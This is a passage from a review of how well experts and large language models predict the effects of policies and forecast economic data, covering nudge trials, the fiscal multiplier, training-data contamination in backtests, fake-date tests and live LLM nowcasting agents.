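Extending a trend cannot show what a policy would change, so governments need theory, experiments, or both to find out. Randomised experiments are the clearest test of theory. Researchers assign a treatment by chance, and the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. If experts record their predictions before seeing the results, researchers can score those predictions much as they score baseline forecasts.

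### Experts predicting experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked economists and psychologists to forecast the results of an experiment with nearly 10,000 online workers. Each worker read one of 18 sets of instructions, which differed by about a paragraph, and then did a dull task, pressing two keys in turn. Some versions offered money, while others used ideas from behavioural economics, such as comparing workers with their peers. The experts saw the results of three versions with different pay rates and forecast the average score in the other 15. Of the 314 experts contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

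The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5 percent of the average score. Individual experts missed by 8 percent, and the average was more accurate than 96 percent of them. Averaging just five experts already brought a large improvement, so a minister who consults only one trusted adviser is giving up accuracy that is easy to get.

Choosing the right expert helped much less. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and experts who had written about a treatment forecast its effect no better than other experts. PhD students did at least as well as the academics. Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors about the size of effects but ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. A ministry needs only the ranking to choose the best of five letters, but it also needs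 the size of the effect to decide whether any letter is worth its cost.

Pressing keys is very different from public policy, and the three known results helped the experts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides broader evidence from 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Average forecasts were again informative, and expertise in the field again made no difference. But forecasters overestimated effects on average, and the more confident ones were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend scaling down the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good forecasting records.

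### Nudges in journals and in government

People can expect too much from a policy because journals publish an unrepresentative set of results. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) studied "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter that try to alter behaviour without changing prices or rules. They compared all 126 trials run by two large US nudge units, teams that test such changes in public services, with 26 nudge trials from academic journals. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people.

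| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26% | 17% |
| Average effect of the nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to no nudge | 33% | 8% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Suppose that a nudge truly raises take-up by 1.4 points from a base of 25 percent, and a researcher tests it on 500 people and compares them with 500 others. The standard error is

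$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{500}} = 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points, so an estimate is statistically significant only if it is above about 5.4 points. If journals accept only significant improvements, every published estimate will be at least 3.8 times the true effect. The nudge units' trials were usually far larger, and DellaVigna and Linos had all the results, including the disappointing ones.

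The journal trials more often used personal contact or changed the default option, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails, so the comparison does not show that the same nudge has less effect at a larger scale. An increase of 1.4 percentage points may also be good value when a letter costs almost nothing. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, most guessed too high, but those who worked on such trials came very close. An LLM that has learned about nudges mainly from journals would probably guess too high as well.

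### Austerity and the fiscal multiplier

Nobody randomises national budgets. Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh (2013), both then at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found another way to test a theory of policy effects in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*. In early 2010, many European governments planned to cut spending and raise taxes. The IMF's growth forecasts allowed for these plans, using some assumption about the multiplier, the amount of output lost for each euro of austerity. Blanchard and Leigh compared the errors in those forecasts with the size of each country's planned austerity:

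$$\text{growth forecast error}_i = \alpha + \beta \times \text{planned austerity}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The error is actual growth minus forecast growth over 2010 and 2011, and planned austerity is a percentage of GDP. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, their errors would be unrelated to planned austerity and *β* would be zero. Across 26 European economies, *β* was about −1.1, with a standard error of about 0.26, and planned austerity accounted for half of the variation in the errors.

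Blanchard and Leigh thought that forecasters had assumed a multiplier of around 0.5. Adding the estimated underestimate of 1.1 gives a true multiplier of about 1.6. If a country planned austerity worth 3 percent of GDP, forecasters would have expected it to lose about 1.5 percent of output, when the actual loss would have been about 4.8 percent.

The forecasters' assumed multiplier of 0.5 was in line with estimates from earlier decades, when central banks could cut interest rates to offset some of the lost output. In 2010 rates were already close to zero, and economic theory implies a larger multiplier in that situation. The forecasters' mistake was therefore partly to extend a past relation into conditions where their own theory gave them a reason to doubt it.

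Critics questioned the causal interpretation. The governments that planned the deepest cuts often had the worst debts and the weakest banks, which could have reduced growth by more than forecasters expected regardless of the multiplier. The European Commission pointed to rising government borrowing costs. The *Financial Times* found that an earlier version of the result depended heavily on Greece and Germany and on the choice of years. Blanchard and Leigh then controlled for debt, banking crises and borrowing costs, and gave unusual countries less weight. The relation remained, but it was weaker in forecasts made later in the crisis. They also warned that a large short-term multiplier is not enough to decide whether a government should cut its deficit.

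The episode is good evidence that official forecasters underestimated the damage, but weaker evidence that the multiplier was 1.6. Applying that figure to a country whose central bank can cut rates would be a mistake.

### Why a measured effect may not carry over

Even a flawless experiment measures an effect on particular people at a particular time. If the effect differs between groups, the average depends on who lives there:

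$$\text{effect in a new place} = \sum_g (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{effect on group } g)$$

Suppose a reminder raises vaccination by 10 points among people who had forgotten their appointment and does nothing for anyone else. The average effect is 6 points in a town where 60 percent had forgotten, and 1 point in a town where 10 percent had. An adviser who knows only the first town's average will expect 6 points in the second town too, which is six times the actual effect. With a theory of how reminders work, the adviser will also know to ask how many people forget.

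The effect on each group may change too. Tessa Bold and colleagues (2018) tested a programme in Kenya that gave schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Pupils' test scores rose when a charity ran it, but not when the government offered teachers the same contracts.

Larger programmes can also affect people outside them. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young French jobseekers who received help finding work. Those who received it were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who did not. A small trial that only compared the two groups would have counted some jobs taken from other jobseekers as new ones. The Lucas critique also implies that people may respond differently to a permanent policy than to a temporary trial.

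In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used an earlier collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes. She tried to predict each evaluation's result from others of the same kind of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, but the average was 0.170, so some predictions were very wrong.

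### Language models predicting experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 could predict experimental results about as well as people. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 predict how people with various backgrounds would respond to each version of a survey, and took the difference in responses between versions as the predicted effect. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, or 0.90 for studies still unpublished when the model's training ended. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4 matched the combined forecasts of 119 experts on one large behavioural study, with a correlation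 of 0.89 compared with the experts' 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

Predictions can correlate highly with actual effects and still get their size wrong, since a model that doubled every effect would have a correlation of 1. Hewitt and colleagues found in the final version of their paper (*Nature*, 2026) that GPT-4 systematically exaggerated effects. Correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

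*The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Advisers need to know about interactions to judge whether a result will hold in a new setting.

Researchers have since trained models to imitate people more closely. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of its training, its answers matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than the original model's did, and 13 percent better than GPT-4o's.

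A simulation can give realistic answers and still get an effect wrong. Suppose people's average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 63 with it. A simulation that gives 62 and 61 is within 2 points of each average, but it wrongly predicts that the message lowers support. Another that gives 50 and 53 is 10 points too low both times, yet it correctly predicts the 3-point increase.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a study of 11 messages about climate change. Compared with ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, the LLMs' errors were only 7 percent larger when predicting individual answers, but more than twice as large when estimating the messages' effects.

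Li and Ji then tried to improve the simulations. Giving the models examples of answers from similar people made individual answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms improved the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. But the theory-guided simulations with GPT greatly overstated how well belief in climate change predicts action, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.11 among real people. Li and Ji used three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so their warning about realism is likely to remain relevant for longer than their error figures.

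Vivalt tested much newer models. She gave each model the plan that researchers had registered before their study, and asked it to predict the size of each effect, with a range, without simulating people. The studies' results became public only in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The main sample had 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials in economics. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, could be tested only on the 862 effects from 21 papers released since May.

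Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. The table shows Vivalt's squared errors on those 21 papers as relative errors, against two naive benchmarks, one that always predicts no effect and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers.

| Model | Relative to "no effect" | Relative to other papers' average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
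| Claude Fable 5 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.78 |

All five models beat both benchmarks. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. When Vivalt subtracts it for the 19 papers with enough information, Astra's error relative to "no effect" falls to about 0.62. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Ranges that should have contained 80 percent of the results contained 75 to 83 percent for every model except GPT-5.1, whose ranges contained 65 percent.

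An error of 0.053 SD can matter because many policies have tiny effects. For a service with 17 percent take-up, it amounts to about 2 percentage points, more than the average effect of a nudge unit's trial. Errors might well be smaller for nudges, but a government could not assume so when deciding whether a nudge is worth its cost.

The sample also favours well-described studies. Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions and could match only about a tenth of them closely enough to a published result. Forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer plans, so they may be worse for a minister's first sketch of a policy, which is usually much vaguer than a registered trial. A few papers with large errors strongly affect the averages. Human experts did not forecast the same effects, so the study does not show whether Astra would beat them. It does show that an LLM can usefully estimate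 what a treatment would change, at least for programmes that researchers can test in a trial.

### When the context changes

*EconCausal* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know how an effect depends on its setting. It collects 10,490 cause-and-effect findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and a result (increase, decrease, no significant effect or mixed). The paper tests 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and several open models.

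When the question described a single setting, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model, scoring 88.4 percent in economics. The average for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI was 78.1 percent. Most published effects are increases, so these scores should be compared with those of a model that always answers "increase". The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 62.0 percent, and its scores match that pattern. When a policy had no significant effect, the models' average accuracy was only 9.5 percent.

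In a harder test, each question included a finding from one setting and asked about the same treatment and outcome in another. In one example, the model was told that a higher subsidy increased the take-up of weather insurance among rice farmers in an experiment in China, and had to predict the effect of a higher subsidy on health insurance in Massachusetts. The commercial models scored an average of 73.9 percent overall, but only 41.3 percent when the two settings had different results. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell less, from 82.4 to 63.4 percent.

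Even a sensible forecaster would show some of this fall in accuracy. The two settings had the same result in 64 percent of the questions, so an earlier finding is evidence about a new place. The averages imply that the commercial models were right about 92 percent of the time when the results agreed. But they also relied on the example when it was false. When Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the wrong result for the first setting, average accuracy dropped to 37.0 percent. An adviser that repeats a minister's mistaken account of what happened abroad could do real damage.

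*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) examined intuition as another source of error. It used 40 well-known policy evaluations, sorted by whether the finding matches what an informed layperson would expect. In one surprising case, a daycare centre introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Four models each answered every case ten times with each of five kinds of prompt, giving 8,000 answers.

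| Model | All questions | Surprising findings, direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6% | 43.2% |

When the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were about equally accurate on obvious findings (68.2 percent) and surprising ones (69.0 percent). When He asked them to reason step by step, accuracy rose by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings but only 13.8 on surprising ones, from which He concludes that intuition still influences the models' reasoning. There were only eight surprising cases of this type, though, so one or two that the models kept getting wrong could account for much of the gap.

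The choice of prompt had larger effects. Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician reduced its accuracy on these three-way questions from 72.0 to 53.3 percent, often because it answered "no significant change". Citing an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect reduced accuracy to 34.2 percent, about what guessing would give. If a ministry tells its AI adviser what other experts think, the adviser may repeat their view.

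He chose famous studies that the models had probably seen in training, so the test measures recall as well as reasoning. Some answers are disputed, such as the finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. GPT-5.2 scored so close to perfect that the 40 cases could hardly distinguish it from a better model.

### Planning a study

When no existing evidence fits, an adviser can propose a study. For *InterveneBench*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 744 published policy studies and asked models to design each one from a description of the policy and its setting. Their main test used 74 studies from 2025, which the models were less likely to remember. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 0.578 out of 1, but chose the right statistical method only 49.3 percent of the time. It would have done better by always choosing difference-in-differences, which compares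 changes over time in places with and without a policy and was used in 42 of the 74 studies (57 percent). Dividing the work among several specialised AI agents raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) also gave the model the data. GPT-5.3 named the right research strategy for 81.0 percent of 174 questions, but got every detail of the design right for only 37.9 percent. The most worrying errors were 42 failures to adjust for differences between the groups being compared. Others were milder, such as using the wrong technical name for the quantity being estimated. The model's estimates were better than its designs, falling within the reference study's margin of error 83.3 percent of the time, and were hardly ever clearly in the opposite direction.

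Both tests compare a model's design with a single reference answer, although a question may have several good answers. None of the four tests from *EconCausal* to *CausalReasoningBenchmark* included GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, the newest models in Vivalt's study. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4.1 on He's cases, so the published scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Do AI models inherit the experts' consensus?

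*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 LLMs with a panel of leading academic economists that the University of Chicago regularly polls. The panel's members had voted on 885 statements about economic policy and finance between 2011 and 2026, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The LLMs included three models each from OpenAI (up to GPT-5.2), Google (up to Gemini 3.1 Pro), Anthropic (up to Claude Sonnet 4.6), xAI (up to Grok 4.1) and DeepSeek.

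The models chose the panel's most common answer between 45.2 percent (Grok 4.1) and 64.6 percent (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. The panel's own members chose it 52.4 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than that. Most misses were small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer 96.6 percent of the time.

The models seem to inherit much of the consensus among economists, along with some leanings of their own. The answers of 13 of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour more government intervention, even after Gürdal and Torul controlled for which question was asked. The models almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists chose 13.1 percent of the time.

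The study measures agreement rather than accuracy. In early 2010, an adviser that repeated official forecasters' view of the fiscal multiplier would have underestimated how much austerity would reduce output. And because the models learned partly from economists' writing, a minister who gets the same answer from an LLM and a panel of economists has not heard two fully independent opinions.

The models matched the panel least often when its members disagreed. This is partly unavoidable, since a divided panel has no clear consensus to match, but the models could have reported lower confidence on those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was noticeably lower on divisive questions, while Grok 4.1's hardly changed. Grok 4.1 reported an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10 despite having the lowest match rate.

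## Tests of AI models as economic forecasters

The first tests of LLMs on baseline forecasts were backtests. In 2024, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked PaLM, an early Google model, to forecast US inflation as if from various past dates. Zhao and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Greenbook. According to *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), LLMs in the early studies tended to beat surveys of economists but had only mild and occasional advantages over the best statistical models.

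### A simulated survey of forecasters

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), Hansen, Horton and colleagues tried to recreate a panel of economists. They wrote a persona for each survey participant from public information such as their job, employer and education. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then answered the survey as each persona for every quarter from 1999 to 2023, given the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys.

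The simulated panel was usually more accurate than the real economists at forecasting one to four quarters ahead, while results for the current quarter were mixed. For output and unemployment, the simulated panel was more accurate in 63 to 81 percent of surveys. Some gains were small. Four quarters ahead, its average error for the three-month Treasury rate was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the economists.

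Hansen and colleagues then took away the model's information step by step. The table shows how much its errors for real GDP grew, as a range across forecast horizons.

| Information the model still had | Increase in GDP error |
|---|---|
| Current data and past survey medians | 4–15% |
| Past survey medians only | 8–37% |
| None | 53–757% |

The economists' past forecasts clearly helped, since the model did fairly well with nothing else. But the last row exaggerates their importance, because the model also lacked all current data. Survey participants forecast the level of real GDP in dollars, so a model without last quarter's level has to start from an estimate. That probably explains why the increase was 757 percent for the current quarter, when an informed forecaster can be very accurate, but only 53 percent four quarters ahead. Giving the model current data without the past medians would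 have isolated the economists' contribution, but Hansen and colleagues did not run that version.

The researchers checked whether the model was simply remembering the outcomes. It was much less accurate when asked to recall the actual figures than when asked to forecast them. For real GDP, its recall error was 38 times its nowcast error. The researchers also tested the model on 2024, after its training data ended. The median economist often beat the median simulated forecaster in that test, but the best simulated forecasters generally beat the best economists. The test covered only four quarters, which is too few to be conclusive.

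A model may still have learned from a figure it cannot recite. After the 2008 crisis, economists kept predicting that short-term interest rates would rise from near zero within a year. The simulated panel kept predicting that rates would stay near zero, and it was right until the Federal Reserve began raising them in 2015. Both a random walk and a model that had read about those years would have made the same forecast, so the backtest alone cannot distinguish between them.

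### How contamination works

Training data can contaminate a model's forecast even if the model looks nothing up. US inflation was 8.5 percent in May 2022, and much text on the internet mentions it. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict such text, so the weights come to reflect the figure. If a researcher later tells the model that it is May 2021 and asks for inflation a year ahead, the weights stay the same. What the model learned about 2022 can therefore still affect its answer, which the researcher then scores against a figure that was in the training data.

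Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo this question, dating it to each day of May 2021. US inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, yet the model predicted a rate of 8.6 percent in 17.5 percent of its forecasts, almost exactly the rate that followed.

Even an occasional leak can change the result of a contest. Suppose a model's honest forecast is *g*, the outcome is *y*, and a share *w* of its answers repeat the outcome. A researcher who averages the answers gets a forecast *f* with a smaller error:

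$$f = (1-w)g + wy \quad\Rightarrow\quad y - f = (1-w)(y-g)$$

If *w* is 17.5 percent, the error shrinks by 17.5 percent. A model with a true relative error of 1.15 would appear to have an error of 0.95 and to beat a naive benchmark that it actually loses to.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu tested an LLM's memory directly in 2025 by asking it for specific past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), it often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking the data nor telling the model to respect the historical date prevented this. Models seem to recall GDP less precisely. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that they mix up figures from different rounds of revision. A model with such imprecise recall would fail a strict memory test, but what it remembers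 could still bring its forecast closer to the actual figure.

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with the problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a statistical test of whether a model's apparent skill depends on memorisation. *Large Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers can trust the average error in a test only if they have some guarantee about the model's training data, and recommends choosing models and designing studies accordingly. One option is to train a series of models on text that ends in different years, but so far researchers have done this only with models far smaller than the leading ones.

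### Changing the date

Many backtests take the easier option of telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev of the Bank of Russia checked whether this works. They gave a model the US interest rate, output growth and inflation at a past date and asked for forecasts a year ahead. They told it to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff three years before that date. They then repeated the request with the same figures and cutoff, but said the figures described early 2030. A model that followed the cutoff instruction would have the same information both times, so its forecasts should be the same.

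Eliseev and Seleznev asked each question 100 times for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed for interest rates, inflation and output growth. The forecasts differed most around the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic.

In November 2008, the interest rate was 1 percent, inflation was 3.7 percent and output had grown by 0.8 percent over the year. When given these figures with their real date, the models usually concluded that a recession was starting. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models emphasized inflation risk more and gave higher forecasts for all three variables. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning for the real date was often sensible and didn't mention anything from after November 2008, so a policymaker reading it would have had no reason to suspect that later information had leaked into the forecast.

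The models also failed when the cutoff was the same as the forecast date, which is how most backtests work. For example, Qwen3 was asked about the following summer's inflation as if it were August 2008, and its explanation cited the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which had barely begun by August.

*Fake Date Tests* also casts doubt on the simulated survey's success with interest rates. For 2010 to 2012, the models almost always forecast rates near zero when they knew the real date, but often forecast higher rates when the same figures were dated 2030. The economic data alone therefore did not lead these models to expect years of low rates. This is only indirect evidence about the simulated survey, because Hansen and colleagues used a different model.

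Some of that extra knowledge might be legitimate, since someone forecasting in 2011 would also have known about the financial crisis. But an LLM has read years of analysis of 2011 and knows little about the months after its own training ended, so a backtest can exaggerate its future accuracy even if no outcome leaks. Eliseev and Seleznev call this *context bias*.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model used later information, because the date itself might affect its answers. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the cutoff close to the models' release and comparing forecasts for different future dates. The date had some effect, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but it was usually much smaller than the differences in the main test. A model could also pass despite using later information, if that information influenced both sets of forecasts equally.

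### ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time

Alam and colleagues compared backtests with a live test of the same model. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation in the current month and each of the next 12 months. They later asked it the same question for dates from January 2019 to April 2024. They compared its estimates for the current month with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily inflation nowcast.

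The table splits the results at April 2023, when ChatGPT's training data probably ended. Each ratio is ChatGPT's error divided by the Cleveland Fed's.

| Period | Ratio of squared errors | Ratio of RMSEs | Wrong direction, ChatGPT | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, before training ended | 2.2 | 1.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, after training ended | 12.8 | 3.6 | 67% | 8% |
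| Live test | 7.3 | 2.7 | 54% | 15% |

The 12.8 figure is a ratio of squared errors, so ChatGPT's typical error was about 3.6 times the Cleveland Fed's. ChatGPT's typical error was about 0.47 percentage points before its training ended and 0.48 in the year after, even though inflation became much steadier and so easier to forecast. The Cleveland Fed's error fell from 0.31 to 0.13. In the live test, ChatGPT's typical error was 0.28 points, but it got the direction of change wrong slightly more than half the time.

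Contamination probably explains only part of the difference between periods. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in this test, so after April 2023 it lacked recent news as well as the answers. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast, by contrast, uses daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices. Alam and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT the top ten results of a web search, which made its forecasts move more but did not necessarily make them more accurate. Their test is strong evidence against asking an LLM to forecast from memory, but weaker evidence about models that search the web for themselves.

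Splitting a backtest at a model's training cutoff can be hard because the published date may change. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge ran to April 2023, but later gave the date as December 2023 in its documentation. A tester who picks too early a date may test the model on months that its training data already covered.

### LLM agents against professional forecasters

LiveMacroEval, the live test by Zhao and colleagues, covers 16 US indicators of production, spending, prices, jobs and housing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 (235B and 80B) searched the web and updated their nowcasts every hour. Zhao and colleagues compared them with an ARIMA model, nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and the Bloomberg consensus, which is the median forecast of a large panel of professionals. The ARIMA model made one forecast at the start of each period and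 never updated it.

An overall score needs some way to combine errors in thousands of houses with errors in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues weighted each indicator by how much surprises in it have moved US share prices since 2010. If an agent's nowcast differs from the consensus, that difference implies a certain movement *r̂* in share prices when the official figure comes out. The score compares this with the actual movement *r* between 5 minutes before the release and 30 minutes after it:

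$$\text{Score} = \frac{\sum r^2 - \sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2 + \sum (r - \hat r)^2}$$

The consensus implies no surprise, so it always scores 0. A positive score means that an agent did better.

| Forecaster | Score | Squared error relative to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 1.06 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 1.28 |

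GPT-5 effectively tied with the consensus, which forecasters rarely beat. The agents don't seem to have copied the consensus, since the gap between it and their nowcasts did not narrow as the release approached. But the score measures success at predicting share prices, which can also move for other reasons, and just two indicators (consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers) make up 61 percent of the weight. The forecast errors themselves show more detail.

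For the February and March 2026 figures, all four agents ended up closer than the consensus on the number of new jobs, producer prices and a survey of service companies. On housing, their nowcasts often became more accurate than the consensus in the final days because the agents kept updating them. None improved on the consensus for consumer prices, retail sales, consumer spending or the PCE price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation. The consensus left little room for improvement on the two inflation measures, as it was within 0.1 percentage points of consumer price inflation in four of the five months tested and exactly right about the PCE index in four of five.

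The agents were also bad at spotting sharp reversals. The table shows three monthly changes, in percent, with each agent's last nowcast before the release.

| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
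| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

Each time, all four agents erred in the same direction, and the consensus forecast was closer to the outcome than any of theirs. Averaging the agents' forecasts would therefore not have helped much. Zhao and colleagues think the agents relied too much on the recent trend.

Other errors appeared in only one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 expected output to grow by 4.24 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure was 1.4 percent and the consensus forecast was 2.8 percent. GPT-5 expected January housing starts of 1.26 million, but the actual figure was 1.49 million. Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment estimate at 3.9 percent for two months while the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 percent.

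The agents used the same news differently when estimating inflation for March 2026. Energy prices had jumped, and on 8 April new reports showed falling gasoline stocks and concern at the Federal Reserve about inflation. GPT-5 raised its estimate that day from about 2.7 to 3 percent, and its last nowcast was 3.3 percent, which matched the official figure. Claude finished at 3.42 percent and Qwen3-235B at 3.2 percent. Qwen3-80B barely reacted and finished at 2.7 percent.

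But a government that consulted GPT-5 at a random hour might have got a much worse answer. Zhao and colleagues simulated betting one dollar every hour on Polymarket, a prediction market, using each forecaster's latest nowcast. On consumer prices in February and March, bets based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts returned 92 percent, and those based on the consensus returned 44 percent. Bets based on Claude's nowcasts lost 72 percent. Those based on GPT-5's lost 40 percent because its hourly estimates kept changing, even though its final nowcast for March was perfect.

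The agents did better at betting on output growth in early 2026. All four made money, and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, although the New York Fed's did better than any of them. On unemployment, Claude made the highest return, while the consensus lost every bet. Some forecasters placed more than a thousand bets, but the output bets all depended on one official figure and the unemployment bets on two, so the results are very little evidence of who would win next time.

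### A team of agents

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried other ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave one version extra financial tools. In another, one agent researched the figures, a second checked them independently and a third reconciled the results. The table measures departures from the consensus in standard deviations of past surprises. On that scale, the actual surprises averaged 0.62.

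| Forecaster | Score | Average departure from consensus | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, single agent | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| Claude with financial tools | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Claude, team of agents | +0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5, single agent | −0.118 | 0.81 | 54% |
| ARIMA | −0.611 | 1.60 | 38% |

The team did best mainly because it stayed closer to the consensus. Let *s* be the actual surprise and *d* an agent's departure from the consensus. The agent has the smaller squared error if

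$$(s-d)^2 < s^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d^2 < 2sd$$

A departure from the consensus improves a nowcast only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the gap between the consensus and the outcome. If the consensus is 2.5 percent and the outcome is 2.7, a nowcast of 2.8 beats the consensus but one of 3.0 does not. An agent that gets the direction right only about half the time should therefore make small departures. GPT-5 got the direction right as often as the team, but its departures were three times as large and it scored much worse.

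The test lasted only about a month, and the team's advantage over a single agent was not statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues scored the agents on share prices. It was significant when they scored the agents on the surprises themselves. Rankings also changed quickly. GPT-5 led the earlier test but scored below every version of Claude in this one.

### What LLMs do by default

A policymaker who asks an LLM for a forecast will often not specify a method. Evidence from the stock market suggests that the model may then rely too heavily on the recent past. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* cites work by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who gave an LLM further training to correct this *extrapolation bias* in its forecasts of stock returns. A simple way to describe the bias is with a forecast based on the average return *μ* and the latest return *r*:

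$$\text{forecast} = \mu + b\,(r - \mu)$$

Suppose a stock returns 1 percent in an average month and returned 6 percent last month. If last month's return contains no information about the next one, *b* should be 0 and the best forecast is 1 percent. A forecaster with a *b* of 0.4 would predict 3 percent. The right *b* depends on the variable. It is close to 1 for a series that behaves like a random walk, so giving weight to the latest value could be harmful for stock returns and useful for interest rates.

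LLMs do not always extrapolate recent trends. In the backtest by Alam and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo predicted that inflation would rise when it was unusually low in 2020 and fall when it was high from 2021 to 2023. These forecasts seem to fit the theory that inflation returns to normal, although the model may also have memorized the outcomes from its training data. In the live test, its forecasts for the following 12 months hardly changed from month to month as new inflation figures came out.

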